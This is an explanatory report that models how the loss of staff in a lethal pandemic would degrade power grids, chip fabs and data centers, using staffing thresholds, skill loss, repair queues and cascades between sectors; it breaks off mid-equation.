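# Staff loss and the failure of power grids, chip fabs and data centers in a lethal pandemic

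## Grids, chip fabs and data centers, and the people who run them

Power grids, chip fabs and data centers are heavily automated, but none runs for long unless people come to work. A power grid is the network of power plants, high-voltage lines, substations and local wires that produces electricity and carries it to customers. A chip fab, or fabrication plant, is a factory that builds computer chips on thin discs of silicon (wafers). A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. Fabs and data centers get their power from the grid, and the grid's controls rely on chips and computers.

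A lethal pandemic would take many workers away from these sites, some for weeks and some permanently, but would leave the machines intact. Wormuth, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics*, a survey of how utilities coped with COVID-19 and earlier outbreaks, point out that illness by itself does not make a power line or a transformer fail. The harm comes from work left undone. It is unclear whether service would worsen roughly in proportion to the loss of staff, or stay almost normal until the loss passed some critical point and then fail.

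No one has directly tested how losing staff in a lethal pandemic would affect power grids, chip fabs and data centers. Other disasters are a limited guide, because storms and earthquakes break equipment but spare most of the repair crews, while a lethal pandemic kills workers and leaves equipment intact. Utilities have operated through several outbreaks since 2002, but according to Wormuth and colleagues, none before COVID-19 had a widespread effect on grid operations. The answer also matters for AI safety, because it bears on whether AI systems could keep running if most of the people who supply their electricity, chips and repairs died.

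The effects of staff loss are hard to assess, in large part because "staff" covers very different jobs, from those that cause trouble if left undone for ten minutes to those that could go undone for a year before anyone noticed.

### Keeping a grid in balance

A grid stores very little energy compared with what it carries, so power plants have to produce as much as customers are using at each moment. Most large generators are heavy machines that rotate in step with one another, and their speed sets the frequency of the supply, which is 60 cycles per second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. If customers draw more than the plants produce, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning machines, and they slow down.

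Engineers measure this cushion, or inertia, in seconds, which is roughly how long the stored energy could carry the full load. Europe's association of grid operators recommends 2 seconds, according to Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates Spain's high-voltage grid. The frequency falls at a rate equal to the missing share of supply times the frequency, divided by twice the inertia. With 2 seconds of inertia, a sudden loss of 5 percent of supply lowers the frequency of a 50-hertz grid by about 0.6 hertz every second until something corrects it.

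Automatic controls handle the first seconds because nobody can react that fast. If the controls correct too little, the frequency stays low. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *How it Works*, a guide to grid operation, low frequency can cause vibrations that permanently damage equipment, so many generators disconnect themselves for protection. Each disconnection removes more supply, which lowers the frequency further and causes more generators to disconnect. If nothing stops it, this chain reaction can bring down the whole grid.

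Human operators work on a scale of minutes to days, and the U.S. Department of Energy describes grid control as a combination of automated and manual control. The United States has more than 60 balancing authorities, the organizations that keep supply and demand equal within their areas. Their operators decide a day ahead which plants will run in each hour, then adjust when demand differs from the forecast. They hold spare capacity that can come on within ten to thirty minutes. If they expect a shortage, they import power from other grids if any is available, ask the public to use less, and as a last resort order utilities to cut off some customers in rotation (load shedding). In February 2021, when extreme cold knocked out power plants in Texas, the state's grid operator ordered load shedding over three days, which kept a partial blackout from becoming a total one. Operators must also respond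 when demand falls. Wormuth and colleagues report that demand in Ontario fell by about 10 percent during the strictest COVID-19 lockdown, and operators had to reduce generation to match.

Few people do this work. In 2025 the United States had about 8,600 jobs for the distributors and dispatchers who direct the flow of power, 29,800 for power plant operators and 5,200 for nuclear reactor operators, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers*. They work rotating shifts of 8 or 12 hours, and plant operators and dispatchers typically need several years on site to become fully competent. At PJM, which coordinates the high-voltage grid in a large part of the eastern United States, control-room operators still train for eight weeks a year, according to PJM's *What Happens in the Control Room* (2026).

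Line crews are a far larger group, with 127,400 US jobs in 2024 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers*. They inspect lines, find defective transformers and switches, and restore service after storms. A town can wait a day for repairs. Engineers test protective equipment, plan maintenance and design replacements. During COVID-19, US utilities classed many of these engineers as non-essential and sent them home. Wormuth and colleagues object to the label because the grid can run without these engineers from day to day but not in the long run.

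### Black start

Restarting a grid is harder than keeping it running. An ordinary power plant needs electricity for its pumps, fans and controls before it can generate any, and it normally gets this from the grid. Restarting a grid after a total shutdown without outside power is called a black start. It depends on plants that can start "from a completely unenergized state" (U.S. Department of Energy, 2019), mostly hydroelectric stations and diesel generators. Operators use one to energize a line to a larger plant, start that plant, and connect just enough customers to match its output. They enlarge this small island of live grid, then join it to others. They have to keep supply and demand balanced at every step, in a system with much less inertia than usual.

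The most recent large example is the blackout of 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. The summary of the official inquiry, ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, lists many interacting causes, including poor voltage control and generators that disconnected one after another. It does not list a shortage of staff. The final escalation took about 90 seconds, according to heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*.

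Recovery took much longer. Red Eléctrica had its first substation live again at 12:43, because the French grid was still running. By 15:30 eight black-start islands were operating in Spain, Power Peak Digest reports, though some early attempts failed and some lines tripped repeatedly. Spanish operators had all their substations live by 4:00 the next morning and had restored 99.95 percent of demand by 7:00, more than 18 hours after the collapse. They did this with a working grid next door and no epidemic. In a pandemic, a grid could be much easier to keep running than to restart, because a crew too small for a black start might still be large enough to run a live grid.

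### Chip fabs

A fab depends on precision. A wafer goes through hundreds of processing steps over months, and each step has to stay within very narrow limits on machines that drift out of adjustment.

Technicians and operators watch those machines hour by hour. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, they control temperature and other settings, inspect wafers under microscopes and record data that engineers use to trace faults. Process engineers work on a longer cycle. They develop and improve the steps so that chips come out consistent and with few defects, according to Karsten and Koslosky's *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (2026). Scientists and engineers make up 39 percent of the US fabrication workforce. The consultancy McKinsey, in *New tactics for new talent*, estimates that one leading-edge fab has 1,100 to 1,350 engineers and 950 to 1,200 technicians.

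Fabs also depend on people they do not employ. The companies that make the tools send their own engineers to maintain them, and ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuit patterns onto wafers, has around 10,000 customer support employees. ASML's *Our business strategy* profiles one of them in Arizona. His day begins with a report on the faults of the previous 12 hours. He studies the machine's data remotely while engineers on the fab floor attempt the repair, and he also schedules routine maintenance. He says the local teams solve about 95 percent of problems and the rest go to a regional network of specialists. ASML says its newest and most complex machines still rely heavily on human expertise, even as automated diagnosis improves.

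US export controls on China give a partial test of what happens when toolmakers' engineers stop visiting fabs. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, told Congress that American toolmakers had halted all on-site and remote maintenance at advanced Chinese fabs, and judged that China likely could not keep its ASML machines running without ASML's help. He favors tighter controls, so he has a reason to rate that dependence highly, and his judgment remains a forecast because ASML has not withdrawn. The effects have been milder where service did stop. At SMIC, a leading Chinese chipmaker, problems with maintenance and newly installed equipment cut the share of usable chips for more than a month in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes*. Tom's Hardware also reports that the memory maker YMTC lost all servicing from foreign toolmakers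 at its Wuhan site. YMTC kept producing and even began making a new generation of chips, but had to divert research engineers to adjusting tools. Both companies kept their own staff, which they could not do in a lethal pandemic.

### Data centers

Of the three, data centers need the fewest workers from hour to hour. Their servers run unattended, and the people who manage the software can usually work remotely. Technicians do most of the on-site work. Electrical technicians look after the switchgear, batteries and backup generators. Cooling technicians maintain the chillers, pumps and fans, and hardware technicians replace failed drives, memory, power supplies and cables.

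Some of these jobs can wait much longer than others. A failed server can sit in its rack for months, because software moves its work to other machines and the site loses very little capacity. A cooling failure is more urgent, because densely packed servers can overheat within minutes and shut down. When grid power fails, batteries typically carry the load for some minutes while diesel generators start automatically. The site then runs until its fuel runs out. A generator that nobody has tested for a year may not start, and staff would discover the fault only when they needed it.

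### Three shapes of failure

Under gradual degradation, service gets steadily worse as more staff are lost. Grid repair behaves much like this. If half the line crews are gone, broken lines stay down longer and more streets are without power at any one time, but most of the grid stays up. A data center without hardware technicians loses capacity in a similar way, one server at a time.

When staffing has a threshold, a site can keep operating as it loses people until it crosses that threshold, and then operations fail abruptly. For example, five operators can cover a control-room desk for all 168 hours of the week by working about 34 hours each. If two fall ill, the other three work 56 hours each. If a third falls ill, the remaining two work 84 hours each, which is twelve hours a day with no day off. The desk is therefore still occupied all week after the loss of 60 percent of its operators.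 After the loss of 80 percent, it is empty for much of the week because one person cannot cover it alone. In practice, performance would decline before the threshold because tired operators make mistakes. The threshold depends on minimum staffing, which is the smallest number of qualified people with whom a site can keep operating, or may legally do so where rules set a minimum.

A service that loses staff can keep running for weeks or months before it fails, because it can draw on stocks and defer maintenance. Wormuth and colleagues note that US power plants hold little coal in reserve and that most of it comes by train, so a shortage of railway workers would affect the grid only as the coal piles shrank. Refueling a nuclear reactor takes hundreds of steps by highly specialized workers, but US reactors refuel only every 18 to 24 months, so a plant that had lost its refueling crew could run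 at full power for most of that time. Until a service fails, an outside observer cannot easily tell whether it is coping with the loss of staff or using up its stocks and postponing maintenance it needs.

One system can follow all of these curves at once. A grid might repair its lines more and more slowly while its fuel stocks run down and its control room is two resignations away from being unable to operate. Operators can also replace one curve with another by shedding load, which turns a sudden collapse into a partial, orderly loss of supply, provided that enough of them are there to order it.

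### Absence and death

The curve a service follows depends partly on whether its missing workers come back. Absence is the temporary loss of a worker to illness, quarantine, caring for others or fear. Absent operators can often still answer the phone, and most return within weeks.

The share of staff absent can be much larger than the share infected. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, three employees at French nuclear plants tested positive, and their employer, Électricité de France, asked several of their contacts to isolate for at least two weeks. A control-room shift shares one room for hours, so one infection in a shift of six can send all six home. School closures keep parents at home, and if the disease kills many of the people it infects, healthy workers may refuse to come in. Some infections may cause no absence, because people with mild cases can keep working without knowing they are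 infected. Employers can limit absences by keeping teams apart. Slovenia's grid operator housed six control-center employees in isolation for two weeks at a time and kept their replacements in quarantine at home.

When a worker dies, the employer loses tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down, such as which valve sticks, which alarm is usually false, and what a tool sounds like before it fails. Wormuth and colleagues call the loss of institutional knowledge a "devastating risk" and expect a utility would have to spend massive sums to regain it.

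Training time may be a tighter limit than money. A line worker needs three or four years before doing most tasks unsupervised, and Karsten and Koslosky cite an industry survey in which engineers new to chipmaking needed one to two years of extra training. These figures hold only if experienced colleagues are alive to teach.

Cross-training workers to do jobs other than their own helps with either kind of loss, and many utilities already give their employees a second role for storms. In normal times employers also hire from one another. Wormuth and colleagues write that US utilities recruit senior engineers almost exclusively from other utilities. They could not fill vacancies this way if every utility were short of engineers at the same time. Transfers can be slow even when workers are willing to move, because a US reactor operator's license covers one plant and an operator who moves to another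 must earn a new one.

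## Models of one workplace that is losing staff

Simple probability shows that a site's spare staff can suddenly stop protecting it. How well they protect it depends heavily on whether workers can cover for one another and whether they fall ill at the same time.

### A minimum crew

Suppose a control room has 20 qualified operators and any 12 of them can cover its shifts. Each operator has the same chance, p, of dying or being absent, and one operator's fate has no effect on another's. The number who remain then follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in 20 tosses of a weighted coin. The chance that the room stays open is the sum of the chances that exactly 12, exactly 13, and so on up to all 20 operators remain:

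P(open) = Σ C(20, k) × (1 − p)^k × p^(20 − k), for k from 12 to 20

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 20. At p = 0.2, 16 operators remain on average and the room stays open with a probability of about 99 percent. At p = 0.4, the average is 12, the minimum needed, and the probability is about 60 percent. At p = 0.6, it is about 6 percent. Each increase of 0.2 in p removes four operators on average, but the first increase, from 0 to 0.2, lowers the probability of staying open by only about 1 percentage point, while the next two lower it by about 39 and 54 points.

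A service that needs several sites at once is more likely to fail. If power reaches a region through ten such control rooms and all ten have to work, the chance that they all do is one room's chance raised to the tenth power, which is about 90 percent at p = 0.2 and 0.6 percent at p = 0.4. At p = 0.4 each room is still more likely than not to stay open, but at least one of the ten almost certainly closes. If the rooms can cover for each other, the relevant figure is the average number that stay open, which falls much more gradually, from 9.9 at p = 0.2 to 6 at p = 0.4 and 0.6 at a still higher p. The same ten rooms can therefore produce either a sharp threshold or something close to gradual degradation, depending on how the service connects them.

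| Chance that each operator is gone | One site that needs 12 of 20 | Ten such sites, all open | One site that needs 60 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 89% | 30% | 99% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.6% | 54% |
| 50% | 25% | under 0.1% | 3% |
| 60% | 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The last column shows that the threshold is sharper for a larger crew, even though it needs the same 60 percent of its people, because chance matters less in large groups. At p = 0.4, the number of survivors typically differs from the average by about two in a crew of 20, or a tenth of the crew, and by about five in a crew of 100, or a twentieth. A very large pool of interchangeable workers would almost certainly stay above its minimum until losses reached 40 percent, and almost certainly fall below it after that. Some small control rooms would close before losses reached 40 percent, while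 others would stay open beyond that point.

### Skills that few people hold

A fab has far more workers than a control room, but they are not interchangeable. For example, a technician who maintains pumps cannot recalibrate a lithography machine. It is better to think of a fab as a long list of skills, each held by a few workers.

If m people hold a skill and each of them dies independently with probability p, the skill disappears with probability p^m. With three holders and p = 0.1, that is one in a thousand. If a site relies on 200 skills with three holders each, the probability that at least one disappears is 1 − (1 − p³)^200, which is about 18 percent at p = 0.1, about 80 percent at p = 0.2 and over 99 percent at p = 0.3.

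The effect on production depends on whether engineers can work around a lost skill. If losing any one skill stops the line, the fab has a threshold at about 15 percent mortality, where the chance of losing at least one passes one half, compared with 40 percent for the control room. If engineers can work around the gaps, the damage grows smoothly with the average number of lost skills, which is 0.2 at 10 percent mortality and 5.4 at 30 percent. Real fabs presumably have some skills of each kind.

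A count of lost skills also leaves out skills that are close to being lost. At p = 0.3, about 38 of the 200 skills would have only one surviving holder, and any of them could be lost with one more death or resignation.

Cross-training, which raises m, works very well against moderate losses but is almost useless against near-total mortality. With five holders per skill, the chance of losing at least one skill at p = 0.3 falls from over 99 percent to about 39 percent. To keep that chance below 5 percent, the site would need seven holders per skill at p = 0.3 and 17 at p = 0.6. At p = 0.9 it would need 79, which no employer would pay for.

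The sum also assumes that holders of the same skill die independently, but they often share an office or a shift. If all three holders always died together, the chance of losing a skill would be p, and losing 10 percent of staff would remove 20 skills on average instead of 0.2.

### Repair backlogs

Control rooms and specialist skills fail when too few people are left. Repair crews fail when work arrives faster than they can do it. Suppose a utility's line crews can fix 100 faults a week and 60 faults occur, so the crews are busy 60 percent of the time. If a fraction f of the crews is gone, the rest are busy for a share of their time equal to

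0.6 / (1 − f)

That share reaches 100 percent when f is 0.4. Up to that point, the crews keep pace on average.

Customers wait longer for repairs well before the loss of crews reaches the 40 percent threshold. Faults arrive at irregular times and some take longer to fix, so a busier crew is more likely to have a queue when the next fault comes in. The simplest queueing model treats the crews as one team and lets arrivals and repair times vary at random. In this model, the average time from fault to repair is proportional to 1 / (0.4 − f), where f is the fraction of crews lost. That time is twice as long as normal when 20 percent of the crews are gone, four times as long at 30 percent and eight times as long at 35 percent. Unlike in the control room, managers can tell from the growing delays that the threshold is near.

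If more than 40 percent of the crews are gone, the backlog grows without limit, though it may grow slowly. If half are gone, the rest can fix 50 faults a week, so the backlog grows by 10 a week and reaches about 520 after a year. If the missing workers return after eight weeks, the backlog is 80 faults, and the full workforce clears it in two weeks. If they have died, the backlog keeps growing until the utility has trained replacements.

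The backlog can also speed up its own growth, because neglected equipment breaks more often and the equipment next to it carries extra load. If, purely for illustration, every 20 unrepaired faults caused one extra fault a week, a utility with half its crews gone would have a backlog of 800 after about 32 weeks, compared with a backlog of about 320 without the feedback. A backlog of 800 would cause 40 extra faults a week, which would use up all the spare capacity of a full crew, so the utility would not catch up even if every missing worker returned that day. With feedback, a site therefore has a time limit as well as a minimum staff level, and it can pass that limit without losing anyone else.

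Crews also reach their limit before they are busy every minute. *Use of Lean Response to Improve Pandemic Influenza Surge*, an assessment of a public health laboratory in British Columbia, treats staff as fully busy when work fills 85 percent of their time, which leaves room for breaks, administration and talking to colleagues. By that standard, the line crews would fall behind after losing 29 percent of their workers, not 40 percent.

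### An epidemic model with a soft minimum and a queue

The most developed model of an organization losing staff in an epidemic comes from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. In *Models for managing the impact of an epidemic*, Bienstock and Zenteno (2012) studied how an organization that must stay open should schedule emergency replacements, or surge staff, when it does not know how fast a flu pandemic will spread.

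Bienstock and Zenteno start from a standard epidemic model that divides people into those who can still catch the disease, those incubating it, those who are infectious, and those who have recovered or died. Each day some people move from one group to the next. They model the general population and the organization's workers side by side, since workers may meet more or fewer infected people than average. Infectious workers stay home, so the model shows how many staff are at work each day, and the planner can add surge staff to that number.

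The paper offers two ways to turn a staff shortage into a cost. The first suits sites that need a minimum crew, and the paper's examples include power plants. The minimum is soft, so the organization can keep operating below it, but at a high cost because it has to buy output from a competitor, hire temporary staff or cut its service. *Models for managing surge capacity in the face of an influenza epidemic* (Zenteno Langle, 2012), a doctoral thesis that extends the paper, gives a version with numbers. A day costs nothing if at least 99 percent of staff are at work. Between 99 and 95 percent, each missing percentage point costs a quarter of a unit. Below 95 percent, each further point costs a full unit.

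The other measure is a queue, like that of the line crews. The load on the organization is the rate at which work arrives, divided by the rate at which the available staff can do it. An epidemic can raise the load by both adding work and removing staff, as when a hospital gets more patients while its nurses fall ill. The queue grows while the load exceeds 1. In Bienstock and Zenteno's model, the cost rises exponentially with the load.

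The planner has to commit to a schedule of surge staff when authorities declare the epidemic, without knowing whether or when the disease will become more contagious. Bienstock and Zenteno use robust optimization to look for the schedule whose worst case is least bad. They tested the method on a hospital modeled on New York-Presbyterian, with 20,000 staff, 900,000 people in its area and 3,000 volunteers who could each serve for up to a week.

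With the queue and no surge staff, the hospital was overloaded for 28 days and the load peaked at about 1.05. The robust schedule cut this to 8 days, with a peak barely above 1. A schedule built only for the single worst epidemic prevented any overloaded days in that epidemic, but it left 13 when the epidemic followed a somewhat different course, against 8 for the robust schedule. Zenteno Langle found that with the soft minimum and no surge staff, absence peaked at 6.9 percent and staffing stayed below 95 percent for 28 days. The robust schedule kept staffing above 95 percent throughout.

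The number of volunteers also had a threshold. In a second experiment, with a slightly more contagious disease, the hospital had 27 overloaded days whether it had no volunteers, 1,000 or 1,500. It had 10 with 2,000 volunteers and none with 2,500. The first 1,500 volunteers made the overload less severe but didn't reduce the number of overloaded days.

These results are weak evidence about a lethal pandemic. Bienstock and Zenteno set mortality to zero in the hospital experiments, so every sick worker came back, and absence in the soft-minimum experiment stayed below 7 percent. The soft minimum also assumes part of the result, because no level of staff loss closes the site. In Zenteno Langle's version, the modeled cost is 36 units for a day with 40 percent of staff missing and 96 for a day with nobody at work, so losing everyone is less than three times as bad as losing two in five. That may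 be reasonable for a company that can buy what it needs from a competitor, but it fits poorly when the pandemic has emptied the competitor's control room too. Bienstock and Zenteno write that power plants probably need some minimum staff to operate at all. The queue is a better guide here because its threshold follows from the rates of arrivals and repairs and doesn't depend on the cost the modeler chooses.

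### Losses that cluster

Colleagues infect one another in an epidemic, so the binomial model is wrong to assume that each operator's fate is independent. In *Adaptive staffing can mitigate essential worker disease and absenteeism* (2021), Aguilar, Roberts and colleagues tracked absence by unit in a Florida hospital during the COVID-19 pandemic. Absence peaked at 28 percent in the general units that did not treat COVID-19 patients, while the COVID-19 units had little more absence than usual. Staff in the general units were 4.6 times as likely to catch the virus, in part because they were slower to get high-grade masks and to keep their distance on breaks.

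Suppose the control room's 20 operators work in five fixed shifts of four, and an infection removes a whole shift or nobody. The room still needs 12 operators, which now means three of the five shifts. Its chance of staying open is about 94 percent at p = 0.2, 68 percent at p = 0.4 and 32 percent at p = 0.6, compared with 99, 60 and 6 percent when operators drop out independently. Losing staff in clusters therefore makes a site more likely to close when losses are modest, but less likely when they are severe. The added risk at modest losses matters more for a service that needs all ten of its control rooms. At p = 0.2, clustering cuts the chance that all ten stay open from 90 percent to 55 percent.

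Employers keep workers in fixed groups because this can lower the total number of infections. Kluger, Aizenbud and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of healthcare worker shift scheduling on workforce preservation*, simulated COVID-19 spreading in hospital wards with 18 or 30 nurses. They counted how often a ward failed, either because it ran out of doctors or because it could no longer limit nurses to 48 hours a week. Wards failed less often when nurses worked 12-hour shifts instead of 8-hour ones, when staff worked at least three days in a row, and when doctors and nurses rotated together. Under that schedule, a patient with an undetected infection exposes fewer workers. Kluger and colleagues warn that their results are meaningful only for comparing schedules, because the actual probability of failure depends on quantities they could not estimate precisely.

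The control-room calculation suggests that fixed shifts must roughly halve the chance of losing an operator to offset the clustering of losses. If they cut that chance from 20 to 10 percent, the room stays open about 99 percent of the time, the same as with independent losses at 20 percent.

Health facilities in Ghana brought staff in by batches so that others could carry on if one batch became infected, and some went from three shifts a day to two, according to the interview study *Maintaining essential health services during COVID-19 in Ghana*. The grid operator PJM split its operators between its main and backup control centers in 2020, as *Data-driven Operation of the Resilient Electric Grid* (2020) reports. All of these measures put fewer people in one place at a time. According to *Personnel Scheduling and Testing Strategy during Pandemics* (2023), a reduced crew lowers the chance of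 an outbreak but leaves less spare capacity to get the work done than full attendance does.

Shared causes, such as school closures, can also reduce attendance at every site on the same day. *Behavioural responses to influenza pandemics* cites a British survey that found childcare and illness together could cut health workers' attendance by 45 percent at the peak of an epidemic. That loss alone would leave the 20-person control room below its minimum staffing on an average day.

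When a shared cause removes staff from a group of sites, the sites tend to stay open or close together. Suppose a disease will remove either 20 percent of operators everywhere or 60 percent everywhere, with equal probability. The average loss is 40 percent, and a single control room has about a 52 percent chance of staying open, not far from the 60 percent in the simple model. But the chance that all ten rooms stay open is about 45 percent, compared with 0.6 percent in the simple model. The average loss is therefore a poor predictor of how many rooms stay open, since the result is closer to all of them or none.

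Utilities have little data with which to estimate how many workers would be absent or for how long. White, Schlegelmilch and colleagues (2020), in *Current Data Gaps in Modeling Essential Worker Absenteeism Due to COVID-19*, reviewed more than 80 publications as they tried to set up an absence model for Commonwealth Edison, an electric utility in Illinois. Two early studies suggested that symptoms in patients who stayed out of hospital lasted about three weeks on average. White and colleagues found no data on how long hospitalized workers took to recover after discharge, and none on absence caused by illness in the family. A curve that plots the chance of failure against the share of staff missing is therefore hard to use, because planners don't know what share will be missing.

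### Longer hours and dropped tasks

A minimum crew of 12 is rarely as fixed as the binomial model implies, because the remaining operators can work longer weeks, as in the earlier example of five people covering one desk. If 12 operators can cover the control room on 40-hour weeks, 10 can cover it on 48 hours and 8 on 60. Lowering the minimum to 8 raises the chance of staying open from 60 to 98 percent at p = 0.4 and from 6 to 58 percent at p = 0.6. Longer hours therefore move the threshold from a loss of about 40 percent of staff to about 60 percent.

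Overtime uses up the reserve that would otherwise absorb the next loss. Overworked people also fall ill and resign, so each departure makes another more likely. *Managing Sustainable Working Hours within Participatory Working Time Scheduling*, a set of interviews with nursing managers and the assistants who fill their shifts, describes an early stage of this. Understaffed wards had more overtime, less time to recover during shifts and shifts without the right mix of skills. If overtime drives out enough people, staff numbers that were falling slowly start to fall sharply.

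The site can also do less work. Some of the wards in the interviews closed beds, and during COVID-19 Southern California Edison postponed planned maintenance that was not critical. Doing less helps most when jobs wait in a queue. Suppose that 20 of the 60 jobs that the line crews do each week are planned maintenance and 40 are urgent faults. If the crews drop the planned work, they can keep up with the urgent faults until 60 percent of them are gone, instead of 40 percent. But planned maintenance prevents faults. If skipping it raises urgent faults from 40 a week to 50, the threshold falls to 50 percent. If they rise to 60, the threshold returns to 40 percent and the equipment is more worn. Skipping maintenance therefore helps only until the neglected equipment starts to break down, which causes a delayed failure.

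A control room can drop far fewer tasks, because somebody has to give the grid full attention at every hour. Longer hours and dropped tasks should therefore help repair crews and data center technicians more than they help control room operators.

### Replacements and the people who train them

Surge staff can soften almost any of these thresholds if they are available in time. Aguilar and colleagues modeled a hospital that either replaces sick workers from a staffing pool or has the remaining workers take over their jobs. Replacement usually kept the peak number of infections lower, which matters most if a site has to stay above a minimum crew. But more people caught the disease over the whole outbreak, because replacements take over the sick workers' contacts and can be infected themselves. The best schedule was to replace sick workers until around the peak and then share out their work.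 It cut the total disease burden by 9.7 percent compared with replacement throughout, and left nearly twice as many workers healthy. Aguilar and colleagues caution that these figures may not carry over to other workplaces, and that workers with unique skills are hard to replace.

Timing is the other difficulty. *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* (2026) simulated an intensive care unit in which extra nurses took two hours to arrive. Over one day of a surge, the unit was short 35 nurse-hours if it called for help only once it was understaffed, and 24 if it called in advance based on a forecast. Bienstock and Zenteno found that in their hospital the right schedule made a difference for less than forty days after the epidemic was declared. They doubt that an organization could make large changes to its plans in that time, particularly if other employers wanted the same people.

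The models so far cover only workers who are already qualified. The same people who are needed at the desk also have to train replacements for the dead. Suppose that a control room needs 12 of its 20 operators to cover its shifts, and that an operator who is free of shifts can train two recruits in a year. If 16 operators survive, 4 can teach, and the room has 24 operators a year later. If 13 survive, one can teach, and the room has 15 after a year and 21 after two. If exactly 12 survive, the room runs normally, but nobody can teach and one resignation would close it. The threshold is therefore sharper than the chance of staying open suggests, because sites just above the minimum recover and sites at the minimum do not.

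By the same arithmetic, a room with 11 survivors would do better than one with 12, because it would have to close. All 11 could then teach, and the room would have 33 operators after a year. This holds only if recruits can learn the job at a site that is not running, but much of what an operator has to learn is how the live system behaves.

As long as some experts survive, the time needed to rebuild a profession grows slowly with the number who died. If each expert trains two recruits, who can then teach in turn, the number of experts triples with each round of training. Getting back to the original number takes about two rounds after a 90 percent loss, four after a 99 percent loss and six after a 99.9 percent loss. For jobs that take several years to learn, even two rounds would take longer than most of the equipment could go without skilled maintenance. If nobody with a particular skill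 survives, people would have to work it out again from manuals and the machines themselves, without the previous experts' tacit knowledge.

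## Models of failure spreading between sectors

A site that keeps enough of its own staff can still close because a supplier has lost too many. A region could lose power this way even if every one of its control rooms still had enough staff to operate. Physicists, engineers and economists have modeled these cascades, but their models disagree about whether the damage grows in proportion to the first loss or suddenly jumps. Nobody has tested any of the models against an event in which essential services permanently lost a large share of their workers.

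### How power, fuel, water and telecoms depend on one another

| Service | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|
| Power | Coal, gas or diesel; cooling water for many plants; telecom links between control rooms, plants and substations |
| Fuel | Electricity for pumps, refineries and many pipeline compressors; water for refining; telecoms to direct trains and trucks |
| Water | Electricity for pumps and treatment; diesel for backup generators; treatment chemicals, which come by road or rail |
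| Telecoms | Electricity; diesel when the grid is down; road fuel for the technicians who visit remote sites |

These needs form loops. A gas-fired power plant, for example, may burn gas that reaches it through compressors running on the plant's own electricity.

*Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes several cases in which one failure spread. An ice storm in southern China in 2008 caused widespread power failures, which disrupted water supply, railways, medical care and supply chains. About 5.8 million people were stuck in railway stations, and 11 provinces had food shortages. In September 2019, Typhoon Faxai cut off power to about 934,000 households around Tokyo and water to about 140,000. Fewer households lost water than power, presumably because many waterworks had backup power or lay outside the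 blackout.

*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) calls a dependency tight if failure spreads through it within 24 hours and loose if that takes days or months. Whether a dependency is tight or loose depends mostly on reserves.

The figures in this example are illustrative, because reserves vary widely from site to site. A region loses grid power and nobody can restore it. Its mobile phone masts have batteries for 8 hours, so most mobile calls fail on the first day. The main telephone exchange and the waterworks have diesel generators with fuel for three days, and the waterworks also holds disinfectant for 30 days. Both sites keep working until the end of the third day, then run out of diesel unless a truck has brought more. The delivery needs a driver, a depot with working pumps and a dispatcher who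 can reach the driver. The blackout has already stopped the pumps, and the dispatcher may be unable to reach the driver. If no diesel arrives, the taps run dry even though the waterworks has enough disinfectant for another 27 days.

If the grid stays up but deliveries shrink, the waterworks does not need its diesel, and its stock of disinfectant determines how long it can maintain output. A stock that covers S days of normal use lasts S / f days when deliveries fall by a fraction f. With 30 days in stock, the waterworks can treat as much water as before for 150 days after losing 20 percent of its deliveries, 60 days after losing half and 30 days after losing all of them. Once the stock runs out, it can treat only as much water as deliveries allow. After a 20 percent loss, output therefore falls from 100 to 80 percent almost overnight, five months after deliveries shrank, even if the truck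 drivers died a few at a time.

How much a waterworks' reserve of supplies helps depends on whether its delivery drivers are sick or have died. If a wave of illness stops half the deliveries for eight weeks, a 60-day reserve outlasts the wave and customers are unaffected. If the drivers have died, the reserve gives the waterworks 60 days to find replacements.

Deliveries can also fall by more than the average loss of staff along the route. If a mine can work at 90 percent of normal capacity, the railway at 80 percent and the unloading yard at 50 percent, the power plant gets 50 percent of its usual coal. Jones, Nozick and colleagues built their rail and port models in *Pandemic Influenza, Worker Absenteeism and Impacts on Critical Infrastructures* around such labor bottlenecks and the delays that build up behind them. They expect services that rely more on information technology than on labor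 to respond differently to staff loss.

Reserves also set a deadline for repairs. Substations usually have backup batteries so that operators can still monitor and control them in a blackout, but most store limited energy, according to Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*. Suppose that the batteries last 24 hours, that a full crew restarts the grid in 12, and that the restart takes proportionally longer with fewer people. A crew that has lost less than half its members finishes in time. If it has lost more than half, the batteries run out first, and then somebody has to drive to each substation and operate it by hand, which takes more people than the crew has. The batteries therefore create a threshold, even though the restart slows only gradually as staff are lost. Korkali and colleagues note that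 communication failures hampered the restart of Italy's grid after the September 2003 blackout, which made the blackout longer but not wider.

### Two networks that need each other

The best-known argument that interdependence makes collapse sudden comes from physics. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modeled two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. A network is a set of points, or nodes, with links between some of them. Each power station and one particular computer need each other to work.

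The cascade starts when some power stations fail at random, along with their partner computers. Losing these stations cuts some others off from the main connected part of the grid. The model counts a node as working only if it belongs to the main connected part of its network, so the stranded stations also fail, as do their computers. Because the computers have different links from the power stations, their network breaks up in different places. This strands more computers, whose partner stations then fail, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail.

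Buldyrev and colleagues solved the model exactly for random networks, in which any two nodes are equally likely to share a link. Let k be the average number of links per node and p the share of nodes that survive the initial damage. In a single network, the share g of those survivors that stay in the main body satisfies

g = 1 − e^(−kpg)

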